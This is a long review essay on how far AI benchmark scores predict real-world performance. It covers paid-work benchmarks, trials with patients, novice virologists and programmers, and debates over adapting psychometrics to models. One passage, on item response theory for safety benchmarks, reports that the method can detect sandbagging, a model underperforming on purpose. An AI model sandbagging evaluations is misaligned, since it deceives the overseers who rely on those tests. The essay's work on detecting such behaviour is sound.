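Before seeing any results, twelve of the study's collaborators predicted how the agents would do. Nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which didn't happen. Half expected the agents to make good use of their own reviews, but the agents didn't. A doctoral student who could run every experiment in a paper would usually have learned, from a supervisor or from earlier failures, when a result is too weak to publish. These agents had the engineering skill without that judgement, and even people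 who study AI agents for a living had trouble predicting which abilities the agents would have and which they would lack.

### Two tests of paid work with very different scores

Some newer benchmarks use tasks from paid work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a price quotation for medical equipment, drawn from 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Experts from the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without being told which is which, and the main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

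*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that freelancers had completed, mostly for clients on the website Upwork. The projects include animations, product designs, floor plans and music. They took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, although half took 11.5 hours or less. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

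| Test | Best score at launch, 2025 | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (Manus) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

Scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both rose quickly, but they are far apart. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 71% of GDPval comparisons at its highest reasoning setting, and completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects at a medium setting. The difference in settings probably explains little of the gap, since no model had passed 5% on the Remote Labor Index by then. Someone who read that a model equals professionals on most real-world tasks would have greatly overestimated its ability to complete a project such as animating an advertisement.

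Much of the difference comes from the kind of work. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, which suit a language model, while the freelance projects usually produce something to look at or listen to. In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, about 46% of the early agents' failed projects were amateurish, and 36% were incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped too soon. The agents succeeded mostly at audio, image generation, report writing and looking up data.

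Brand and Burnham doubt that a perfect score on either test would mean a model could take over a whole job. The models get all the information they need at the start and submit their work once. An employee has to find out what a client wants, look for the right file among hundreds of old ones, and revise the work when the client is unhappy. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and found that models did worse on GDPval when the instructions left out some of the context.

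When a score counts ties as well as wins, two equally good professionals would each score above 50%. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, for a win-or-tie score of 74%. If two equally good professionals tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% and score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro was well above that, so the experts preferred its work on these tasks. Similarly, a second freelancer would not score 100% on the Remote Labor Index, because clients would sometimes prefer the first freelancer's version. Without knowing what a second freelancer would score, it is hard to say how far behind people a score of 15.8% is.

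For newer models, the GDPval results often come from a different version of the test, run by the company Artificial Analysis, which rates models using Elo, the system used to rank chess players. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1861 for Claude Opus 5, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons with the other model. Because the ratings are relative, they show which model does better work but not whether the work is good enough to send to a customer.

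The Remote Labor Index offers a clear example of a score that ranks models correctly and still misleads. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace slow human evaluation with an AI judge. The researchers adjusted the judge until its scores for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' combined figure of 3.3%, then tried it on two newer models.

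| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge's ranking of the models correlated .90 with the human ranking. A company that only wanted to know which model was best could have relied on it. A company deciding how many freelancers it still needed would have expected two to three times as much usable work as it got. A benchmark can also rank models well but overstate how much usable work they will produce. Even if its scores correlated highly with results at work, the second company would still need to know how much usable work to expect at each score.

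In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen. To notice this, the judge would have had to open the 3D file and inspect it, and current AI models are still poor at using 3D software. When a human designer presents a realistic picture of a room, the client can usually assume it was made from a usable 3D model.

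METR's time horizons assume that tasks taking people longer are harder for models. This holds fairly well in programming, but on the freelance projects the models' success rates did not fall as the human working time increased. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person but which the models still can't do, while the models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Knowing that a model can complete 16-hour programming tasks therefore does little to help an employer predict whether it can do a two-hour design job.

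### Patients who consult a model

In a test like GDPval, the model gets a complete description of the task, which ordinary users have to write themselves. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested how much this matters in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read about a medical situation, named conditions that might explain it, and chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

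When the researchers gave the models the same descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who consulted the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

The conversations help explain the loss. Users left out symptoms that mattered, and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion or couldn't pick it out from several wrong ones. A doctor who can name the condition from a full description also knows what to ask when the description is incomplete, because medical training teaches both. The models had the knowledge without the skill of drawing the facts out of a worried person. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by a language model. The simulated patients did better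 than the real people, so a hospital that tested a chatbot this way would have been too optimistic.

The models in the trial are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. But most medical research could not detect this improvement. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, nearly half of more than 500 clinical AI studies used exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data.

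### Beginners in a virology laboratory

Researchers also worry that models could help someone make a biological weapon. One way to measure the danger is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats the test as a measure of risky virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a whole biological attack. In 2025 leading models were already outperforming experts on several biology benchmarks. We would assume that a person with such scores had years of laboratory experience.

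Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether access to AI models helps beginners do physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who spent eight weeks on five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The researchers chose these models for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and other biology benchmarks.

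Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The trial found no sign that the models helped people finish, but it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

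Results on the separate tasks look somewhat better for the models. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at keeping human cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of beginners could complete a task with the internet alone, an estimated 14% could do so with a model, with an interval from about 7% to 26%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

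The benchmark questions don't test manual skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them. Poor use of the models may also have contributed. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, although 172 of the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test depend on one.

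But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. In one task the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals, so some of the failures came from the models' mistakes. The trial can't show how much each cause contributed.

Almost everyone in this trial failed, even with the equipment and materials provided, so an expert's score on the benchmark doesn't mean that a model can turn a beginner into an expert. The trial doesn't show that models are harmless either. The interval includes more than a doubling of success, and the participants were beginners with four hours of training in how to use AI. Someone with laboratory experience might gain much more from the same answers. Later models may also make fewer mistakes, and other people may build better tools around them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. To find out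 whether a 2026 model is dangerous, a government would need a new trial, preferably a larger one that includes people with more skill.

### Programmers who felt faster than they were

Experienced users don't always gain from a capable model. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 programmers worked on real tasks from software projects they already knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers took about 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

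These programmers knew their projects in detail, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. They also had to read and correct what the models wrote. The trial is a good reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate how much time AI saves them, but 16 experts working on familiar code are a poor guide to programmers in general.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, instead estimated that returning participants finished about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the estimate for returning participants as essentially unchanged from the first study, apparently because the negative number METR used to report time saved was misread. METR calls the new figures very weak evidence. Some programmers kept tasks they no longer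 wanted to do without AI out of the study, which probably removed the tasks on which AI helped most.

### Faster coding without many more releases

Even when workers speed up, their employer may not produce much more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose that writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and that planning, reviewing and testing make up the other 64%. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the total falls to

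0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 ≈ 0.77

of the original time. The team can then produce about 30% more releases. The 36% is only an example, and more coding activity isn't quite the same as faster coding, but no fault in the model is needed to produce such a gap.

In practice, the rest of the work may take longer than before. *Vibe Coding* cites data from Faros AI, which analyses software teams' records, on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains from AI persisted, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than those gains. Longer reviews could mean that reviewers had more code to read. The extra bugs suggest that some of the code was also worse, in which case the organisation had to deal with faults that a test of short programming problems had missed.

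People have good intuitions about bottlenecks. They don't expect a factory to double its output because one worker on the line has become twice as fast. A company that hires a brilliant programmer but makes her wait two weeks for every review will see little benefit, and it wouldn't conclude from this that her exam results were wrong. Low output after a company adopts AI is equally weak evidence that the model's coding scores were wrong.

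### When a test understates what a model can do at work

Brand and Burnham report that the first agents tested on the Remote Labor Index had an hour for each project and lacked much of the software a designer would use. In the latest evaluation, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it. The rise in scores from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects better conditions as well as better models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75% after some of these improvements in conditions, which suggests that better models account for much of the rise, but nobody has tested this by running the old models under the newest conditions.

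GDPval's scores also depended on small details. GPT-5 often produced documents with obvious formatting errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work by turning the files into images and looking at them, and gave it some other general advice, experts preferred its work about five percentage points more often. OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified that faulty tests can hide ability too.

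Low scores can also coexist with useful help. The Remote Labor Index gives a model nothing for a project that is almost good enough, while a designer might happily take it as a first draft. Even finished projects can save time at a low success rate. Suppose that a freelancer lets a model attempt a project, checks the result, and does the whole job herself if it isn't good enough. If the job takes her H hours, checking takes c hours and the model succeeds with probability p, her expected time is

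c + (1 − p) × H

She saves time whenever c is less than p × H. For a project of 28.9 hours and a success rate of 15.8%, the check must take less than about 4.6 hours. With a one-hour check, she would save about 3.6 hours per project on average, even though the model fails five times out of six. This estimate leaves out the cost of running the model and is based on the assumption that its successes are spread evenly over long and short projects.

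The calculation also holds only if she can tell good work from bad, as a professional designer probably can. Someone who knows nothing about design may accept the misshapen bathroom, so for him the same model with the same score could be worse than no help.

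## Arguments over whether human measurement theory can be adapted to AI

Trials of real work are slow and expensive, so a test whose score had a definite meaning for models would be useful. Researchers disagree about how to get one. Some would drop exams written for people and start again. Others would keep the statistical methods behind those exams but recalibrate them on models, or define difficulty independently of any group of test-takers. The most cautious expect a benchmark only to rank models.

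### The case against human tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue for replacing human tests with tests designed for AI. A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm might display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead. They think a model's score on a human test often similarly lacks the meaning it would have for a person.

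Their argument starts from how psychologists build a test. Trying out the questions on a sample of the people the test is for gives the designers an estimated formula that links each question to the trait they want to measure. In its simplest form, it is

score on the question = α + λ × trait + noise

Here α is the score to expect from someone with an average level of the trait, and λ is how strongly the trait affects the answer. Both numbers are estimated from people's answers, so they may be different for a language model. The trait may also take another form in a model, or not exist at all. Sühr and colleagues conclude that a model's score doesn't measure the human trait until someone has estimated the formula again for models and shown that it still holds.

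The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is narrower than the paper's title. The premises show only that α and λ may differ for models. The only data the paper works through come from a personality questionnaire, where one question's λ was .60 for people and .25 for repeated runs of GPT-4. Researchers have to find out exam by exam whether the formula for an exam question carries over to models.

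Human measurement theory could carry over to AI in part. Suppose that people of average ability score 70% on a question and models of average ability score 40%, and that each extra unit of ability adds 10 points in both groups. Only the intercept, α, differs. A model then needs an ability three units above the model average to reach 70%, so equal scores don't mean equal ability. But a 10-point gap between two models still reflects the same difference in ability as a 10-point gap between two people, and the question is still useful for comparing models with each other. Psychologists call this weaker condition metric invariance.

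Many uses of a human exam don't require people and AI to share a trait. A university that wants to know whether students could cheat with a chatbot only has to give the chatbot the exam. A chess program can earn a rating by playing people, and that record of games justifies using the rating to predict its results against other people, even if the program works nothing like a human player. Sühr and colleagues themselves accept that comparing models with people on human tests can be informative, and that leaderboards are useful for comparing models.

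The argument does show that we can't infer a model's wider abilities from its exam score the way we do with people. A hospital that expects a model with a high score on a medical licensing exam to handle the simpler parts of a doctor's day is assuming that the score reflects the same ability in the model as in doctors. Sühr and colleagues worry that exam results encourage this kind of trust, and mention three lawyers whom an American judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented. The worry is reasonable, but the example is weak, since there is no evidence that the lawyers trusted the AI because of its bar exam score.

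Some critics also object to a common way of defending benchmarks. Suppose researchers claim that a new test measures general intelligence because models that score high on it also score high on other intelligence benchmarks. If the other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the correlation is evidence that the new one doesn't either. All of them might be measuring how much computing power went into training the model. A better defence would be to predict a result that is unlikely unless the test measures what its makers claim.

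### The same exam for students and chatbots

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues tested measurement invariance directly on exam questions in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. They used a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken, and the 40 mathematical questions from a university entrance exam that over 4,800 people had taken. Six chatbots, one older and one newer from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took both tests 20 times.

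The researchers then used the method that test-makers use to look for unfair questions. For each question, they fitted

log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × rest + b₂ × group + b₃ × rest × group

where "rest" is the number of other questions the test-taker got right, and "group" is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, a person and a chatbot who do equally well on the rest of the test have the same chance on this question. If only b₂ differs from zero, the question favours one group by the same amount at every level of ability, much like a different α. If b₃ differs from zero, the size of the advantage depends on ability, much like a different λ.

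Ten of the 22 chemistry questions and ten of the 40 entrance exam questions worked differently for chatbots. One of the chemistry questions measured students' ability too poorly for its result to be reliable. For seven of the ten entrance exam questions, the advantage changed with ability, so those questions did not meet even the weaker condition. The table shows some of the chemistry questions with large gaps.

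| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whether mass changes in a reaction | 48% | 98% |
| Tracking a solution's concentration through several steps | 43% | 92% |
| Identifying oxidising and reducing agents | 37% | 80% |
| Interpreting diagrams of a solution | 92% | 48% |
| Working out a mass from a volume of gas | 83% | 46% |
| Comparing volumes of gas | 78% | 37% |

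Students averaged 71% over all 22 questions and chatbots averaged 76%, but knowing which questions students found hard did not help predict which ones the chatbots would miss. In the published figures, the correlation between how often students and chatbots got each question right was about −.07. A teacher who saw only the averages would miss this and think the chatbots were like a slightly better class. On the German medical exams, the correlation was low but positive.

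The chatbots' 120 answer sheets are weaker evidence than they seem because they came from running six chatbots 20 times each. The quirks of those six could look like the habits of a large group. Zeinfeld and colleagues checked for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with random samples of students, and their method raised very few. But those samples contained separate people rather than repeated runs of a few test-takers, so the check could not reveal this problem. The results are therefore more reliable for these six chatbots than for chatbots in general. Some of the chatbots' mistakes may also have come from misreading figures rather than from not knowing chemistry, since they received each test as a single file with its pictures.

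Two chemistry experts examined the questions that had worked differently for chatbots and humans. They thought the chatbots did well where strict rules protect against common misconceptions, such as the idea that table salt is made of atoms rather than ions. They thought the chatbots did badly where a question relied on diagram conventions or a subtle phrase, such as a remark that two gas volumes were measured under the same conditions. The experts knew in advance which group each question favoured and didn't compare these questions with the others, so their explanations are best treated as hypotheses.

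Researchers who want to use models as stand-ins for students have also found that models and people respond differently to test questions. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) concludes that the correlations between models' and people's results are probably too low to be useful for judging single questions. Agreement was better in reading comprehension than in history or economics. Large models were good at finding the correct answer but bad at predicting which wrong answers would tempt people. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews evidence that strong models often preserve much of the human order of difficulty, though how much varies widely between subjects and tests. But they score far too high, at the 95th to 99th percentile of American pupils in mathematics and reading. Telling a model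 to play a particular kind of student often changes its score very little, and OpenAI's o1 got 99% right whichever student it was playing.

An exam calibrated on people can therefore misrepresent a model's abilities, as Sühr and colleagues feared. The extent of the problem depends on the subject and the format. Judging by the figures for reading, some exams may transfer to models much better than others.

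### What benchmarks claim to measure

Benchmarks written for models avoid human calibration, but their makers still have to show construct validity, meaning that the test measures the ability it is said to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review led by Andrew Bean, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring weaknesses in how benchmark makers define what they are measuring, choose tasks and calculate scores. The review's eight recommendations include defining the ability, keeping other abilities out of the test, choosing representative tasks, using statistics when comparing models, and studying the errors. Most of these would be familiar to anyone who designs school exams.

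BBQ is a test of social bias in AI models. One of its questions says that John and Mary are going to the gym and asks which of them is stronger. The correct answer is that we can't tell. TecnoAndroid's *Benchmark IA sotto accusa* describes the work of Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong of Stanford, who point out that a prejudiced model will pass if it recognises the trick question, and an unprejudiced one will fail if it misreads it, so the score partly reflects reading skill. They recommend two checks that psychologists have long used. Tests of the same property should give similar scores (convergent validity), and tests of different properties should give distinguishable scores (discriminant validity). When Koyejo and Truong's group examined 56 popular tests, the results often contradicted one another.

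MMLU, the benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, has a simpler problem. Sühr and colleagues note that it has 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry, although nobody has argued that law is a better sign of general intelligence. If further training raises a model's accuracy by 10 percentage points in law but lowers it by 50 in chemistry, the model answers about 176 more law questions correctly and about 152 fewer chemistry questions, so its MMLU score goes up.

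Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, tested whether MMLU's total score combines separate abilities. They used item response theory to estimate two abilities for each of 1,000 open models from its answers, one for science and mathematics and another for all the other subjects. The two abilities had a correlation of .965, which is reliably less than 1, so they aren't identical. But across models as different as these, either one predicts the other very well.

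The distinction matters more among the top models, whose scores are close together. About 78% of the questions cover subjects other than science and mathematics, so the total score depends more on those other subjects. Paquin and Jain calculate that a company choosing 50 models by total score for work that requires scientific reasoning would miss 11 of the 50 it should have chosen, or about 22%. Chance alone would cause some differences like this among models with similar scores, but the company would still do better to look at the science score.

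Paquin and Jain also claim, on weaker evidence, that MMLU mainly measures recall of facts rather than reasoning. They tried to predict each question's difficulty from nine features of its text, including the depth of reasoning it seems to require and the share of words that are names. Together, the features explained under 4% of the differences in difficulty. Only the share of names clearly had a different effect in the two groups of subjects, making science questions harder but having no effect on the others. The grouping is also a crude way to separate reasoning from recall, since it puts formal logic with the humanities and college biology, which requires a lot of memorising, with the sciences. The audit does show that MMLU's total gives more weight to some subjects than a user may want, which is a good reason to publish the scores separately.

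### Recalibrating the tools on models

If a human exam misleads because its α and λ came from people, an obvious remedy is to estimate them from models instead. Paquin and Jain tested how stable such estimates are by randomly splitting their 1,000 models into two halves and calculating each question's difficulty separately in each half. The two sets of difficulties correlated at .992. Models evidently have their own order of difficulty, which researchers can measure precisely.

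The figure probably exaggerates how well the order would hold for a new model from a new developer. Many of the 1,000 models are near-duplicates, and the full set covers only 50 combinations of model family and size, so a random split puts closely related models in both halves. Splitting by family, with all the Llama models in one half and all the Qwen models in the other, would be a harder and more useful test.

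Other statistical tools from psychology need similar adjustments but otherwise work as they do for people. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applies two of them to more than 4,000 models. Confirmatory factor analysis tests whether scores fit a structure the analyst specified in advance. Generalizability theory divides the variation in scores among its sources, which helps separate real differences between models from noise.

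*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), published by the British government's AI Security Institute, fitted item response theory to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions were enough to estimate a model's full score if a program chose each question based on the earlier answers. This cut the cost of testing by 97 to 99%. The method could also detect crude sandbagging, which means performing badly on purpose, and could reveal when a company had replaced the model behind its online service. Methods developed for testing people were therefore useful for two problems that people taking school exams rarely cause.

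Ten well-chosen questions can only reproduce the full benchmark's score. If a biased model passes the bias benchmark BBQ by recognising that the questions test for bias, it will pass a short version too. Recalibration makes a test more precise and cheaper to run, but someone still has to show that the test measures what it is meant to measure.

Another open question is which models should count as the population. Sühr and colleagues raise this as an unsolved problem for any new science of AI measurement, including their own proposal. A test-maker can draw a sample of 17-year-olds, but nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be, or whether one model should count as an individual or as a whole population of possible respondents. A question's difficulty estimated on 2024 models may be wrong for 2026 models if training methods have changed. On the other hand, researchers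 can run experiments on models that psychologists can't run on people, such as changing a model's training data to see whether its score changes as the theory predicts.

### ADeLe: rating the demands of each task

ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), which Lexin Zhou and colleagues describe in *Nature* (2026), is meant to avoid the problem of choosing a population of test-takers. Item response theory estimates a question's difficulty from which test-takers get it right. ADeLe instead rates what the question requires, so the rating doesn't change when new models take the test.

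The method begins with 18 rubrics written by people. Each describes increasing levels of one demand, such as logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of natural science, or how unusual the task is. A language model rates every question on all 18. The researchers then test a model on many rated questions and plot its success rate against the level of each demand. Suppose it solves 90% of the questions at level 2 for logical reasoning, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5. Its logical reasoning ability is about 4, the level at which it succeeds half the time. Repeating this for the other demands gives an ability profile.

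A program predicts whether the model will solve a new question by comparing the question's demands with the model's earlier results. If the question requires level 5 natural science but only level 2 logical reasoning, a model with level 3 ability in natural science will probably fail, however easy the reasoning is. An average benchmark score can't be used to predict this failure.

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on 15 language models and 63 tasks. Its predictions were better than those of programs that learned directly from the wording of the questions, especially for tasks and benchmarks missing from the training data. Those unseen tasks and benchmarks are the right basis for comparison, because a program can often predict success on a familiar kind of question just by recognising it.

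Success at prediction is also a reply to part of the case against human tests. The names of the scales come from human psychology, but a scale for reasoning can be useful even if it measures different things in models and people. It only has to help predict what models will do, which researchers can check.

ADeLe's weak point is its rubrics, which people wrote and which therefore describe what people think makes a task demanding. Counting the letters in "strawberry" would presumably get a low rating on nearly every scale, so ADeLe would predict success, although models have often failed at it. The car wash question might get a low rating too. Unless the rubrics include whatever makes such questions hard for models, ADeLe will miss some of the failures that surprise people most. Using a language model to rate the questions could make this worse, since it may miss the same trap as the models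 being tested. Designers could add a scale for each weakness only after someone had discovered it.

### Ranking models without measuring them

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, expects much less from them. Sühr and colleagues summarise his 2025 book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, as an alternative to their own view. By their summary, benchmarks have driven progress because researchers can try any method and the benchmark rewards whatever improves the score. This requires only that the score rank the methods correctly.

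The best-known evidence comes from two sets of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for each, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy changed a good deal on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed almost the same. Other researchers have since found stable rankings under many other changes.

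Sühr and colleagues agree that such rankings are valuable but say they are stable only among models trained on the same data. They also note that later studies found cases where models that did better on one test set did no better, or even worse, on another. This restriction seems too strict for language models. Xiao and Cheng ranked models from different developers with different training data, and rewording the questions hardly changed the order. However, rewording questions is a smaller change than switching to a new task, and models with similar scores can still change places.

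Sühr and colleagues also call specific accuracy figures essentially meaningless, because small random fluctuations affect them. This overstates the problem. Rebuilding the photograph tests changed the models' accuracy in a fairly regular way; otherwise, their ranking would not have survived. A score of 80% does mean that the model answered 80% of those questions correctly in that set-up, but its relation to the score on other questions is unknown.

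A ranking is enough for a researcher choosing between two training methods. But as with the AI judge of freelance projects, a correct ranking doesn't show whether any of the models is good enough, so the top model on a leaderboard may still be too unreliable for a hospital.

### An experiment that would separate the positions

None of these researchers would treat a model's percentile on a human exam as equivalent to a person's, and all agree that a benchmark can show which of two very unequal models is better. They disagree about whether a score can predict how well a model will do on a task that no model has tried.

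Forecasts could settle much of this dispute. Researchers would calibrate their tests on today's models, then publish predictions of how models from other developers will perform on new kinds of task. They would compare these with two crude predictions, one based on each model's average benchmark score and the other on how hard people find the tasks. Most of the tasks should be ones on which the predictions differ, because a result that every method predicted doesn't show which method is better.

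Krumdick and colleagues passed an easier version of this test by predicting new models' scores from a few answers. It was easier because other models had already attempted the tasks. Only a method that estimates difficulty from the task itself, such as ADeLe, can make a detailed forecast for a task that no model has attempted.

If ability profiles consistently outperformed both crude methods over several generations of models, the adapted tools would have earned the kind of trust that psychologists' tests have, whether or not the abilities resemble human ones. If the profiles worked for familiar tasks but failed on new ones, Sühr and colleagues would have a strong case that models need concepts of their own. If the forecasts ranked the models correctly but got their success rates badly wrong, Hardt's position would be the safest, and anyone who needed to know whether a model was good enough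 for a particular job would have to try it on that job.
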